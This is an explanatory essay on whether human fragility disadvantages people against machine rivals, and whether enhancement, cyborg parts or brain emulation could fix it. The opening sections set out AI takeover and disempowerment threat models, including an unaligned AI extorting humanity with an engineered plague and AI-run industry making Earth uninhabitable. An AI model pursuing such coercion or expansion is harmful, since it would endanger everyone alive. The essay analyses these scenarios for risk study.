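# Making humans less fragile: enhancement, cyborgs and mind uploading as answers to machine competition

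## Why human fragility could be a disadvantage against machines

Humans need oxygen, clean water, regular food, mild temperatures and some protection from infectious disease, while machines need electricity, materials and repair. This difference has mattered little so far because every economy in history has depended on human workers and has had to keep them alive. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end that dependence. If software and robots did nearly all work, including making more software and robots, an economy could keep growing on a planet too hot or too poisoned for people. Anyone who still wanted people to live there would be at a disadvantage against rivals who did not, because keeping people alive would add expense and create an extra vulnerability.

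This dependence on narrow physical conditions is called human fragility. One proposed answer is to change humans. The mildest version is enhancement, which uses genes or drugs, for instance, to take a living body beyond normal human function. A cyborg keeps a living brain but depends on built-in machine parts. The most extreme version is whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular brain and run a model of it on a computer, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. People have long wanted longer lives and sharper minds for other reasons, but on this view humans should become robust because they will otherwise lose ground to machines that already are.

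Whether that is a good reason depends on how much fragility really costs, and in what kind of contest.

### Decline without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose power without any AI system disobeying them, unlike in the familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, payments for labor make up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending around 70 percent, and every state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Once machines do the work, that dependence ends. Votes and boycotts then weaken too, because a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little to lose by ignoring its citizens. Firms and states that keep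 humans in charge fall behind those that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment, and fragility matters mainly in the worse one. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that keep them alive fail for lack of paying customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes extinction from the permanent disempowerment of humans who survive and may even prosper. Survivors count as permanently disempowered if they have lost practical influence over what AI systems are for and have no realistic means of regaining it, and a physically tougher body would not change either condition.

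The best-known forecast of the deadly version comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 percent. He assigned 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The other 50 were for a slower path, in which humanity survives the arrival of AGI, gradually cedes the Earth to it, and dies of pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Critch placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

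His mechanism depends on which industries survive. Mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight are together enough to make and maintain machines, while health care, farming, education and entertainment serve only people. If the industries that machines need become fully automated and trade among themselves, they can continue without human producers or customers. Critch had told this as a story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies automate their management, then their engineering, and come to deal mostly with one another in what he calls a production web. For years they sell people cheap goods. Later, when they no longer have to please anyone, they deplete arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen until nobody can live. People die because they need these resources and factories do not, even though no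 one in the story decides to kill them.

Critch offers no calculation for the 50 percent. His main reason for it is that he expects between 1 and 10 percent of humans to tolerate the replacement of humanity by machines, and to gain power by doing so until they too are dead. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. So in his account, people would die because they are fragile and because human indifference keeps anyone from stopping it. He wants the industries that care for humans to stay rich and powerful enough to lobby on people's behalf, and he does not conclude that people need rebuilding.

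Critics doubt that people would put up so little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for containing only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in these scenarios watch their society slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, unlike people in earlier upheavals. John Clark Levin argues in his *Shortform* that humans would fight back against runaway industry, so it is unlikely to kill them passively and incidentally unless they had lost all power almost at once. Both objections make Critch's ending less likely, but humans would still be more vulnerable in a fight because they need to breathe and machines do not.

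### Copying the rival's strategy

A well-known argument implies that if people compete using their own AI, their values should not put them at a disadvantage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published the argument in 2019 and called its central premise the strategy-stealing assumption. An aligned AI here is one that tries to do what its users want, while an unaligned AI pursues something else (paperclips, in the stock example).

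If humans with aligned AI control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent, the human side can be divided into 99 groups, each as large as the unaligned AI. If every group can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain long-run influence, each should end up on average with as much influence as the unaligned AI, and the human side as a whole with 99 percent. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for, since they do not yet know what they will want in the long run. An AI that wants to make paperclips and people who want a good world build the same power plants and the same defenses until they start using their influence for their different goals.

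Christiano went on to list eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and human fragility is the fourth. Aligned AI will presumably try to keep its humans alive, because they want to live and because they need time to work out what else they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips can exploit this. It can threaten to release an engineered plague, or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and the human side has no matching move, since a paperclip-maker has no lungs to threaten. (Christiano noted that the asymmetry could also run the other way, because machines rely on complicated infrastructure of their own.)

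Christiano saw a longer-lasting problem underlying the threat. "Do what this human wants" is a simple description of a set of values only while the human is alive. An AI that follows it can ask her what she wants, watch how she reacts and check again when circumstances change. If she dies, anyone who wants to go on serving her values needs a written account of them that covers cases she never met, and nobody knows how to write one. A goal like "make paperclips" stays just as clear after the person who first wanted the paperclips dies. An agent acting for humans therefore has to protect them both because it cares about them and because they are the only full record of what it should care about. He considered storing people for later revival a workable last resort, and almost certainly an unnecessary one.

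The severity of this second problem depends on how well a model of a person could stand in for the person. A model that gave her considered judgment in every new case would solve the problem. But a model that good would already be most of the way to an emulation, so the argument leads toward changing humans even without considering their vulnerability to plagues.

### Who has to be strong

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished three things that discussions of human competitiveness tend to conflate: labor, the values that direct the labor, and the things valued. In his example, parents hire a security guard to watch over their sleeping children. The guard supplies the labor, the parents' care for the children directs it, and the children are what is valued, regardless of how well they could do the guard's job.

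Carlsmith says bluntly that, at the limit of what technology allows, humans will almost never be the most efficient choice for a job. Human values might still be able to compete, because AI could do the work for people and under their direction. Much of the enthusiasm for "keeping up with AI" seems to miss this. A person whose implant lets her work twice as fast would still be far less efficient than a data center, and if aligned AI can do the work anyway, her extra speed isn't needed.

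The children and the parents are both fragile. The children can catch a plague no matter who guards the door. By Christiano's argument about instructions, the parents are also a weak point, because they are the ones who know what they want for the children. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans among several ways in which good values might carry an inherent handicap, along with things like refusing to lie or steal. He distinguishes these from the difficulty of getting AI to follow any chosen values at all. The handicap would remain even if engineers solved that problem completely.

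Human fragility is a disadvantage only against certain opponents. A tyrant who needs living subjects shares this weakness. The rival to worry about has machine-centered values, which it can satisfy without humans or human-like minds. The extreme case is what Carlsmith calls a "locust", which wants only to grow.

### What a livable planet costs

Human fragility is a disadvantage against such a rival in two ways. Protecting people is a continuing burden, because it means leaving land unbuilt, keeping the air clean, and slowing down or moving factories. Fragility also leaves people exposed to threats.

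Arithmetic helps with the running cost. The growth rates that follow are invented, and the example is an illustration, not a forecast. Let a human-centered bloc, meaning a group that gives weight to human lives, start with 99 percent of all resources, and let a machine rival start with 1 percent. The rival grows at a rate *g* per year, compounding continuously. The bloc spends something on keeping conditions livable and grows at *g* − *d*. After *t* years the bloc holds 99 × e^(−*dt*) times as much as the rival, and the two are level when

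*t* = ln(99) / *d*

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.595. If the bloc's handicap, *d*, is half a percentage point (0.005), the rival needs about 919 years to catch up, compared with about 46 years if *d* is 10 percentage points. After a century, the bloc still has 98 percent of everything with the smaller handicap, but less than half of 1 percent with the larger one.

The size of *d* matters a great deal, and it depends on the kind of cost. If the cost is fixed, the bloc pays the same amount every year however rich it becomes, say 10 percent of its starting output, and reinvests the rest at 5 percent. After 50 years the payment is less than 1 percent of output, and after 100 years it is less than a tenth of 1 percent, so the gap in growth rates closes. In the long run the bloc does as well as if it had started with nine tenths of its resources and paid nothing, and its lead over the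 rival settles at about 89 to 1 instead of 99 to 1.

A proportional cost takes 10 percent of output every year. This permanently lowers reinvestment by a tenth, which reduces growth from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. This is the half-point case, in which parity comes after 919 years. In a machine economy growing 100 percent a year, the same proportional cost reduces growth by 10 percentage points, and parity comes after 46 years.

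| | Fixed cost | Proportional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at the start | 10% of output | 10% of output |
| Payment later on | same amount, a vanishing share | always 10% of output |
| Bloc's lead over the rival | settles near 89 to 1 | falls without limit |
| Parity at 5% growth | never | about 919 years |
| Parity at 100% growth | never | about 46 years |

In both proportional cases, the rival doubles about 66 times before it catches up, growing to roughly 10^20 times its original size. The cases differ only in how fast this happens. The sun gives off around 20 trillion times the power that humanity now uses, which allows about 44 doublings if economies need energy roughly in proportion to their size. Both sides would then run out of sunlight before a rival with a ten percent edge caught up. A proportional cost can still make the human side lose, but only if the cost is large or the race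 continues beyond the solar system.

Bodies need about the same amount of food and space however rich the world is, which suggests that the cost of sustaining them is fixed. Christiano has guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an all-out AI expansion by more like a month than a year, a small loss that occurs once. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was more worried in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He granted that keeping humans alive may turn out to be very cheap, and that people might enjoy a long and luxurious retirement while the machine economy grew. But he worried about what happens after enough doublings, when land or energy becomes scarce again. By then, the acre that keeps one small group of people alive might be able to support perhaps millions of virtual beings, so the opportunity cost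 of leaving it to those people would rise every year even if they never used more of it.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on how much is available beyond Earth. If machines can expand into space, a planet set aside for people is a shrinking share of a growing total, and the cost of reserving it is close to fixed. If growth stays on Earth, the share doesn't shrink, and setting aside a fifth of the land will always cost a fifth of whatever all land is then worth.

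Air and temperature are harder to protect because nobody can fence them off. Industry gives off heat, so a limit on how warm the planet may get also caps industry, which is worse than losing a percentage of it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives boiling the oceans as one way industrial expansion by AIs could kill humans by default, if the AIs' motive to spare them were too weak to justify the sacrifice. A bloc that respects the limit has to stop growing on Earth once it gets there. A rival that ignores the limit outgrows the bloc and also makes the planet too hot for the people the bloc was protecting to survive.

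### Threats from a weak rival

Compounding growth doesn't affect how exposed a side is to threats. A rival with 1 percent of the world's resources may never catch up, but it can still have a plague to use as a weapon. How much it can extort depends on what the other side would lose, in this case everyone, and on whether it could really carry out the threat.

The evidence on that last point is thin, and part of it is reassuring. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organization, studied whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try. The scientist reported in Scientific American that this would be very hard but not impossible. But the team deliberately considered only extinction, and a blackmailer could succeed with a lesser threat, since a believable chance of killing one person in ten would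 sway most governments.

The human side can defend itself by threatening the rival's factories in return, or by committing in advance to refuse all blackmail. With 99 times the rival's resources, it can also produce many vaccines, air filters and sealed shelters. Whether that is enough depends on how many resources attack takes compared with defense, and nobody knows this for future pathogens. If a small attacker can force a large defender to protect everyone on the planet, the defender must continually divert resources to protection, and divert more whenever the attacker improves.

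Human fragility could be a disadvantage because people are exposed to threats and because keeping them alive and safe takes resources. Exposure to threats is the stronger reason to think fragility matters, since a rival that is losing on every other measure can still gain by threatening people. The resources needed to protect people would be ruinous only if they grew in proportion to total resources and took up a large share of them.

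### The proposal to change humans

If human bodies are the weakness, people can protect them or replace them. In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the version of Critch's post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued for replacement. The reader wrote that governments can only delay the coming explosion in machine intelligence, so humanity should put its fate in the hands of those willing to transform themselves to keep up. The reader expected a short period of cyborgs, "with pure digital humans taking over after a few years". The vast majority of people would stay as they are and become something like wards of the state, at the mercy of the transformed humans and the AI. The reader called this clearly risky, and tolerable only so long as the transformed "remain human in their fundamental values" and the AI stays aligned or at least obedient. Critch had allowed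 in the post that becoming a cyborg might be fine for some people, but he rejected sacrificing humanity to get there.

The reader's plan is mostly about keeping pace with machines in intelligence. Addressing fragility takes more than that, and the plan would do so only if all six of the following claims are true. Even if each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance that all six are true would be only about one in four.

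1. **Fragility is a real disadvantage.** Keeping humans alive has to cost enough, or expose their side to enough blackmail, to change who ends up with influence. A small fixed cost and a good defense against pathogens would make this false.
2. **Engineering can remove it.** Tougher bodies, machine parts or emulation must take away more weak points than they add, and must arrive in time to matter. A person running on a computer does not catch influenza, but does need the computer.
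3. **The person survives the change.** If scanning a brain destroys it and the result is somebody new, the procedure has not rescued anyone from fragility.
4. **The values survive the change.** A robust successor who no longer cares about human lives, human experience or human choice is one more competitor. This can fail even where the person survives, since people change their minds when their circumstances change, and few changes of circumstance are larger than losing a body.
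5. **Competition then leaves those values alone.** The pressure that made biology a burden does not stop once biology is gone. If caring about others, or resting, also slows a mind down, rivals who edit such things out of themselves will have the same kind of edge over emulated people that machines had over living ones.
6. **The result beats protecting humans as they are.** The alternatives include reserved land, limits on pollution, disease defenses, treaties between the powerful, and the human-serving industries that Critch wants to build up. Most people might never agree to a new body, and if they have to be protected anyway, the cost and the exposure are still there after the volunteers have changed.

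## Tougher living bodies: gene changes, implants and artificial organs

Physiologists have measured how much heat, bad air and radiation a human body can take, and engineers have made similar measurements on computers. Comparing these measurements shows how much tougher a person with a living brain would have to become to be no more fragile than a computer.

### Where the body's limits lie

A person in a hot room loses heat mainly by sweating, and sweat cools the skin only as it evaporates. Heat researchers therefore use wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which is close to the lowest temperature evaporation can produce in that air. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued from physics that nobody could survive for long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C. Overheated skin is about 35 °C, so above that limit a person gains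 heat however much she sweats.

Laboratory trials have since found that people begin to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35 °C. For *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022), a team at Pennsylvania State University had volunteers do light work in a climate chamber to find the point at which their core temperature stopped holding steady and began to climb. In humid air this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C on average, and no one reached 35 °C. In hot, dry air it happened at 25 to 28 °C, according to Penn State, because the air heated the skin faster than sweat could cool it. The physics behind the 35 °C limit was sound, but according to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, the limit applies to healthy adults at rest, while in daily life people move about, wear clothes and often have little wind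 on them.

A climbing core temperature takes time to kill, and Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) estimated how long in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. They found the threshold for each of 12 volunteers, around 32.3 °C, and then brought the volunteers back for sessions of up to nine hours above and below it. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 33.7 °C, core temperature rose continuously, and the team projected heat stroke within ten hours. At 30.9 °C it still rose, but so slowly that they projected heat stroke would take more than a day. Many volunteers could not finish the hotter session, which was held at 42 °C and 57 percent humidity, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*.

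Older people tolerate less heat. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates that older adults in the shade cannot survive six hours above 46.4 °C at 10 percent humidity. Under the 35 °C wet-bulb rule, the limit at that humidity would be 60 °C or higher.

Ordinary computers run best at about the same air temperatures that suit people. Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency program, gives 18 to 27 °C as the recommended range for air entering a server, and NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets the same range for astronauts' cabins. But servers can tolerate a wider range than people can. Under 2011 industry guidelines that TechTarget summarizes, the toughest class tolerates 5 to 45 °C.

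Special circuits can survive much harsher conditions. NASA's *Integrated Circuits to Enable Exploration of the Harshest Environments* describes silicon carbide chips that ran for over a year in an oven at 500 °C, and others that ran for 60 days in a replica of the surface conditions on Venus. But the memory chip among them had only 195 transistors, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions. Machines doing heavy computing on an extremely hot planet would still need cooled buildings, just as people would.

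People differ from machines most in their need for air. Normal air is 20.9 percent oxygen, and OSHA's *Oxygen Concentration Effects* (2018), a chart for American workers, gives 19.5 percent as the minimum for safely entering a confined space. At 8 percent, a person can recover if rescuers arrive within five minutes, has an even chance of dying after six, and dies after eight. At 6 percent, coma sets in after 40 seconds. Even a gas that isn't poisonous can kill by displacing oxygen. The US Chemical Safety Board found 85 incidents of asphyxiation by nitrogen, which makes up most of normal air, in the United States between 1992 and 2002.

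Carbon dioxide is harmful even when there is plenty of oxygen. Outdoor air is about 0.04 percent carbon dioxide. *Carbon dioxide* (1994), from the US workplace-safety research institute NIOSH, reports signs of intoxication after half an hour at 5 percent and unconsciousness after a few minutes at 7 to 10 percent. NIOSH treats 4 percent as immediately dangerous. Computers need neither gas, and some data centers keep the oxygen in their server rooms down to about 15 percent to prevent fires.

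People seem to need little food and water by comparison. For each crew member, NASA plans for an average of 3,035 kilocalories and at least 2.5 liters of water a day, plus about a kilogram of oxygen in its figures for long missions (NASA, 2023). Spread over a day, 3,035 kilocalories is about 147 watts, a fraction of what a single top-end AI chip draws. The difficulty is that people need this energy as food. A solar panel turns about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, while crops store around 1 percent or less of it as food and also need mild weather and clean water.

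The gap between bodies and machines is easier to measure for radiation. Absorbed doses are measured in grays (Gy), or joules per kilogram. According to *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a fact sheet for doctors from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a dose of about 2.5 to 5 Gy received within minutes kills half of those exposed within 60 days, and about 10 Gy kills everyone. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) reports that Google put one of its ordinary AI chips in a proton beam. The memory began to show irregularities at 20 Gy, but the accumulated radiation had caused no permanent failure at 150 Gy, the highest dose tested. NASA's *Space Radiation Effects on Electronic Components in Low-Earth Orbit* (1996) rates radiation-hardened parts to withstand 2,000 to more than 10,000 Gy. Doses in silicon and flesh are not strictly comparable,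 but correcting for that would hardly close so large a gap.

Radiation also causes errors in electronics, because a single particle can flip a stored bit. NASA put the rate for commercial parts in orbit at about one error per hundred thousand bits a day, which would mean some 80,000 errors a day in a gigabyte of memory. Error-correcting codes repair most of these errors, more completely than the human body repairs its DNA.

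Infection has no single threshold, since it depends on the pathogen. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. Computers are vulnerable to malicious software instead of pathogens, so attackers can design threats to them too, but no engineered virus can threaten both humans and computers at once.

| | Living person | Ordinary electronics | Hardened electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | core temperature climbs at a wet-bulb reading of roughly 25–32 °C | 18–27 °C recommended, up to 45 °C for some servers | over a year at 500 °C, for very simple chips |
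| Oxygen | coma in 40 seconds at 6% | none needed | none needed |
| Carbon dioxide | unconscious in minutes at 7–10% | harmless | harmless |
| Radiation | 2.5–5 Gy kills half | memory errors from 20 Gy, chip still working at 150 Gy | 2,000 to over 10,000 Gy |
| Supplies | food, water, oxygen | electricity, cooling | electricity |
| Infection | pathogens | malicious software | malicious software |

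### Adapting the astronaut

The idea of changing the body to suit hostile surroundings is older than modern AI. In September 1960 the engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline published *Cyborgs and Space* in the magazine *Astronautics*, coining the word "cyborg". They thought it more logical to adapt astronauts to space than to take an Earth-like environment along for them. They compared an astronaut in an air-filled cabin to a fish going ashore in a bubble of water, which could burst.

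They wanted devices that would regulate the body without its owner having to think about it. Their working example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly released a drug at a fixed rate. They also proposed a sensor that would inject protective drugs when radiation rose. Another proposal was a fuel cell running in reverse, which would break down carbon dioxide and return the oxygen to the blood so the astronaut would not need to breathe.

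Part of what Clynes and Kline had in mind now exists. People with diabetes wear pumps that automatically adjust their insulin according to a glucose sensor. But nobody has built the device that replaces breathing, and 66 years later every astronaut still travels in an enclosure with breathable air, for which NASA sets cabin limits. This record shows that engineers found it easier to enclose the body than to change it when lives depended on the result. It doesn't prove that the body can't be changed, because space agencies never tried very hard to change it.

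### A protein from tardigrades

Tardigrades are a favorite source of genes for making human bodies tougher. They are animals up to a millimeter long that live in water or in thin films of it. Some species survive radiation doses of 4,000 or 5,000 Gy, according to *A computational structural study on the DNA-protecting role of the tardigrade-unique Dsup*. That is roughly a thousand times the dose that kills half of exposed humans. In 2016 Takuma Hashimoto and colleagues in Japan found one of the proteins involved and named it Dsup, for damage suppressor.

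They then put the gene for Dsup into cultured human kidney cells and exposed those cells, along with unmodified ones, to X-rays. *DNA Protection Protein, a Novel Mechanism of Radiation Tolerance* reports that the cells with Dsup had about half as much broken DNA, while *Antioxidant Defense in the Toughest Animals on the Earth* puts the reduction at up to 40 percent. The cells had either suffered fewer breaks or repaired them faster. To find out which, the researchers kept the cells on ice during the irradiation and checked the DNA immediately afterwards, before much repair could happen. The cells with Dsup already had fewer breaks, so the protein was preventing them. Dsup attaches to the packaged DNA in the cell nucleus and shields it from hydroxyl radicals, the reactive molecules that radiation creates in water.

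If the protection worked equally well in every cell of a person, and the risk of death depended only on the amount of broken DNA, halving the damage would double the dose that kills half of those exposed, from 2.5–5 Gy to 5–10 Gy. That would matter a great deal to an astronaut or a cancer patient, but even the doubled dose is below the one at which the memory on Google's chip began to malfunction.

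Later work makes even that look optimistic. *Proteomics Reveals How the Tardigrade Damage Suppressor Protein Teaches Transfected Human Cells* reports that in human cells under stress, Dsup not only shields DNA but also alters the activity of the cells' own genes for DNA repair and cell division. Nobody yet knows what that would do to a person over decades. The most worrying result comes from Escarcega, Patil and colleagues (2023), who put the gene into neurons from rat embryos in *The Tardigrade damage suppressor protein Dsup promotes DNA damage in neurons*. The protein caused breaks in the DNA, packed it more tightly and led the neurons to degenerate. Results from rat neurons in a dish may not hold in a human brain, but a protein that protects kidney cells and harms neurons is a poor candidate for every cell of a person.

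Doctors may be able to use Dsup without changing anyone permanently. In 2025 Ameya Kirtane, Giovanni Traverso and colleagues delivered temporary genetic instructions for making the protein to the mouths and rectums of mice, then exposed them to radiation to imitate cancer treatment. This cut DNA breaks in those tissues by about half. *DNA and RNA Damage, Protection, and Repair in Desiccation-Tolerant Metazoans*, a review from June 2026, calls Dsup the clearest example so far of a protein from animals that survive drying out that might become useful in medicine, and describes other tardigrade proteins as much less developed.

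The tardigrade is also a misleading model because it performs many of its famous feats, such as surviving a few minutes at 150 °C or decades at −20 °C, while dried out and inactive. A person who could survive a bad century only in that state would have no influence on what happened during it.

Proposals for long space missions go beyond Dsup. In *The Next 500 Years* (2021), Christopher Mason, a geneticist who has studied astronauts for NASA, proposes engineering people to live on other worlds, possibly using genes from other species. Others would start with rare human variants, such as those that give some families unusually dense bones. Natural variation also includes adaptations to thin air, though no human variant removes the need to breathe. People live permanently in La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town at about 5,100 meters, where a breath provides as much oxygen as air with about 11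 percent oxygen would at sea level.

### Embryos and the time problem

Embryo selection can only choose among such natural variants. Parents using in vitro fertilization (IVF) have several embryos tested and implant one with a favorable genetic score. Clinics already screen embryos for serious inherited diseases, and several American companies also sell scores for common diseases and for traits like height and intelligence. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimeters of height, over the average. Better scores would increase these gains, but selection still couldn't produce a person who can live without oxygen, because neither parent has a gene for that.

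Gene editing could in principle introduce something new. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to resist HIV by disabling a gene called *CCR5*. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly used the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget law to stop the agency from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted them. Even so, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to research whether embryo editing can be made safe.

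Even if no law prevented them, inherited changes would come too late for the contest described earlier. A person born from an embryo edited in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048, and in Critch's forecast the last people die that decade. The world has more than 8 billion people and around 130 million births a year. If every baby born from now on were edited, only about one person in six would carry the change after ten years, and all of them would be children. IVF accounts for fewer than one birth in a hundred.

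This objection weakens if AI takes much longer to displace people. It could also partly weaken if AI greatly speeds up biology. Better AI can help find useful genes faster, but children born with those genes would still take just as long to grow up.

Adults need treatments that work on the bodies they already have, and gene therapy can provide them for some tissues. In 2023, regulators first approved a sickle cell treatment in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. Blood is easy to remove, and the liver readily absorbs injected gene therapies. The brain is much harder to reach, and no current method can edit most of its cells.

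Vaccination is an old technology, but it is the quickest enhancement for adults. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, count COVID-19 vaccines as part therapy and part enhancement, because a vaccine protects ordinary health by giving the body an immunity it did not have. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and by December several countries were vaccinating the public. If a weak rival's leverage comes from the threat of plague, vaccines address that threat faster than any inherited change could.

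But vaccines and the *CCR5* edit only work against pathogens that somebody has already identified, so a designer of plagues can look up what people are immune to and choose something else. Nyerges, Vinke and colleagues (2023), in *A swapped genetic code prevents viral infections and gene transfer*, gave bacteria a more general defense. They rewrote part of the genetic code of *E. coli* so that viruses could no longer use its machinery to copy themselves, and none of the viruses they tested could infect it. Doing this for a human would mean making changes throughout the genome and starting from a single cell, so the 20-year wait would apply again. It also wouldn't protect against bacteria, fungi or poisons.

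### Machine organs

Machine parts have the advantage that surgeons can put them into adults. Some already keep people alive who would otherwise be dead.

The artificial heart is the most advanced replacement for a whole vital organ. The BiVACOR heart is a titanium pump with a single moving part, a rotor suspended by magnets so that no parts rub together. In November 2024, surgeons in Sydney implanted one in a man in his forties, who lived with it for more than 100 days, partly at home, until he received a donor heart. He needed an external controller and batteries throughout.

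Many more people have a pump that assists their natural heart. In a large American trial of the most successful model, the HeartMate 3, about 58 percent of patients were still alive after five years. That is an excellent result for people with advanced heart failure, but it would be terrible for healthy people. No current machine organ is good enough that a healthy person should want to trade their own for it.

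A machine organ can also need more from its surroundings than the living one did. A dialysis machine typically passes half a liter of treated water per minute across a membrane from the patient's blood. A four-hour session uses 120 liters, and most patients have three sessions a week, for a total of 360 liters. That is about 20 times the minimum NASA provides for an astronaut's intake over the same period. Dialysis patients therefore depend more on clean water and electricity than people with working kidneys do, and a hostile rival could disrupt both supplies. Future implants may need much less.

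Artificial limbs have improved greatly, and a prosthetic hand withstands heat and poison that would injure a living one. But it does little to help a person survive, because people rarely die from lacking a hand.

The logical end of this series is a living brain in a body made entirely of machinery. Nothing close to it exists. Surgeons have tried a related operation, giving a head a new living body. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes how the neurosurgeon Robert White moved a monkey's head to another monkey's body in 1970. The animal lived for several hours but could not control its new body because White had cut the spinal cord. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero now points to an experiment in which three pigs could stand and walk unsteadily again after surgeons cut their spinal cords and rejoined them with a sealant. Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation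 in Lausanne, thinks people should "pay zero attention." Even if the operation worked, the patient's new body would be as fragile as the old one.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine. Some use sensors on the scalp, but the more precise ones need electrodes inside the skull. Doctors have implanted these electrodes almost exclusively in people with paralysis or other severe disabilities.

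Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and had 21 people in its trials two years later. The device has 1,024 electrodes on threads thinner than a hair. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the shoulders down, used it to move a cursor and reached about 8 bits per second, a measure of how quickly he could make correct choices. University groups have done better with speech. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man whose motor neuron disease had made his speech almost unintelligible. With 256 electrodes implanted in his brain, he could express himself at about 32 words per minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation, and the system got 97.5 percent of the words right.

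Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It aims to develop brain interfaces that use ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes in brain tissue. At launch, it had a research program but no patients.

More electrodes will probably raise these rates, but the brain may not have much more to send. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of typing, speaking, gaming and memory contests, and concluded that human behavior runs at roughly 10 bits per second, though the senses take in far more. If that is right, Arbaugh's cursor was already close to the ordinary human limit.

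Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, derives a similar limit from a small model of consent. Let *Φ* be the processing capacity of the living brain and *F* the flow of information between brain and machine. The amount of thought a person can put into a decision that is really her own is *g*(*Φ*, *F*), which rises with both. But the brain has to handle the flow, so *F* cannot exceed *Φ*, and the amount of thought cannot exceed *g*(*Φ*, *Φ*), however fast the machine is. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which many people would accept, that the steps that make consent valid take place in the person's own brain.

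Kitamura proposes getting around the limit by adding brain organoids, which are lumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. This would add to human fragility, since the extra tissue needs oxygen, sugar and a steady temperature like the rest of the brain. Interfaces in general have little to do with fragility, because a person who thinks or types faster still suffocates in 40 seconds. Musk wants them so that people can keep pace with AI.

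### A chain with a brain in it

Suppose the machine organs did become excellent. Engineers have a simple rule for a system that stops when any one of its parts stops. If the parts fail independently of one another, the chance that the system gets through the year is the product of the chances for each part:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

None of these numbers can exceed 1, so *R* cannot exceed the smallest of them. The following example uses invented figures for a person who depends on a brain and three other organs.

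| | Each of three organs | Brain | Chance of surviving the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living organs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 95.1% |
| Perfect machine organs | 1.00 | 0.98 | 98.0% |
| Fairly good machine organs | 0.97 | 0.98 | 89.4% |

Perfect machine organs would more than halve the risk of death, from 4.9 to 2 percent. The remaining 2 percent would come from the brain, through strokes, tumors and dementia. Machine organs slightly worse than living ones would instead more than double the risk.

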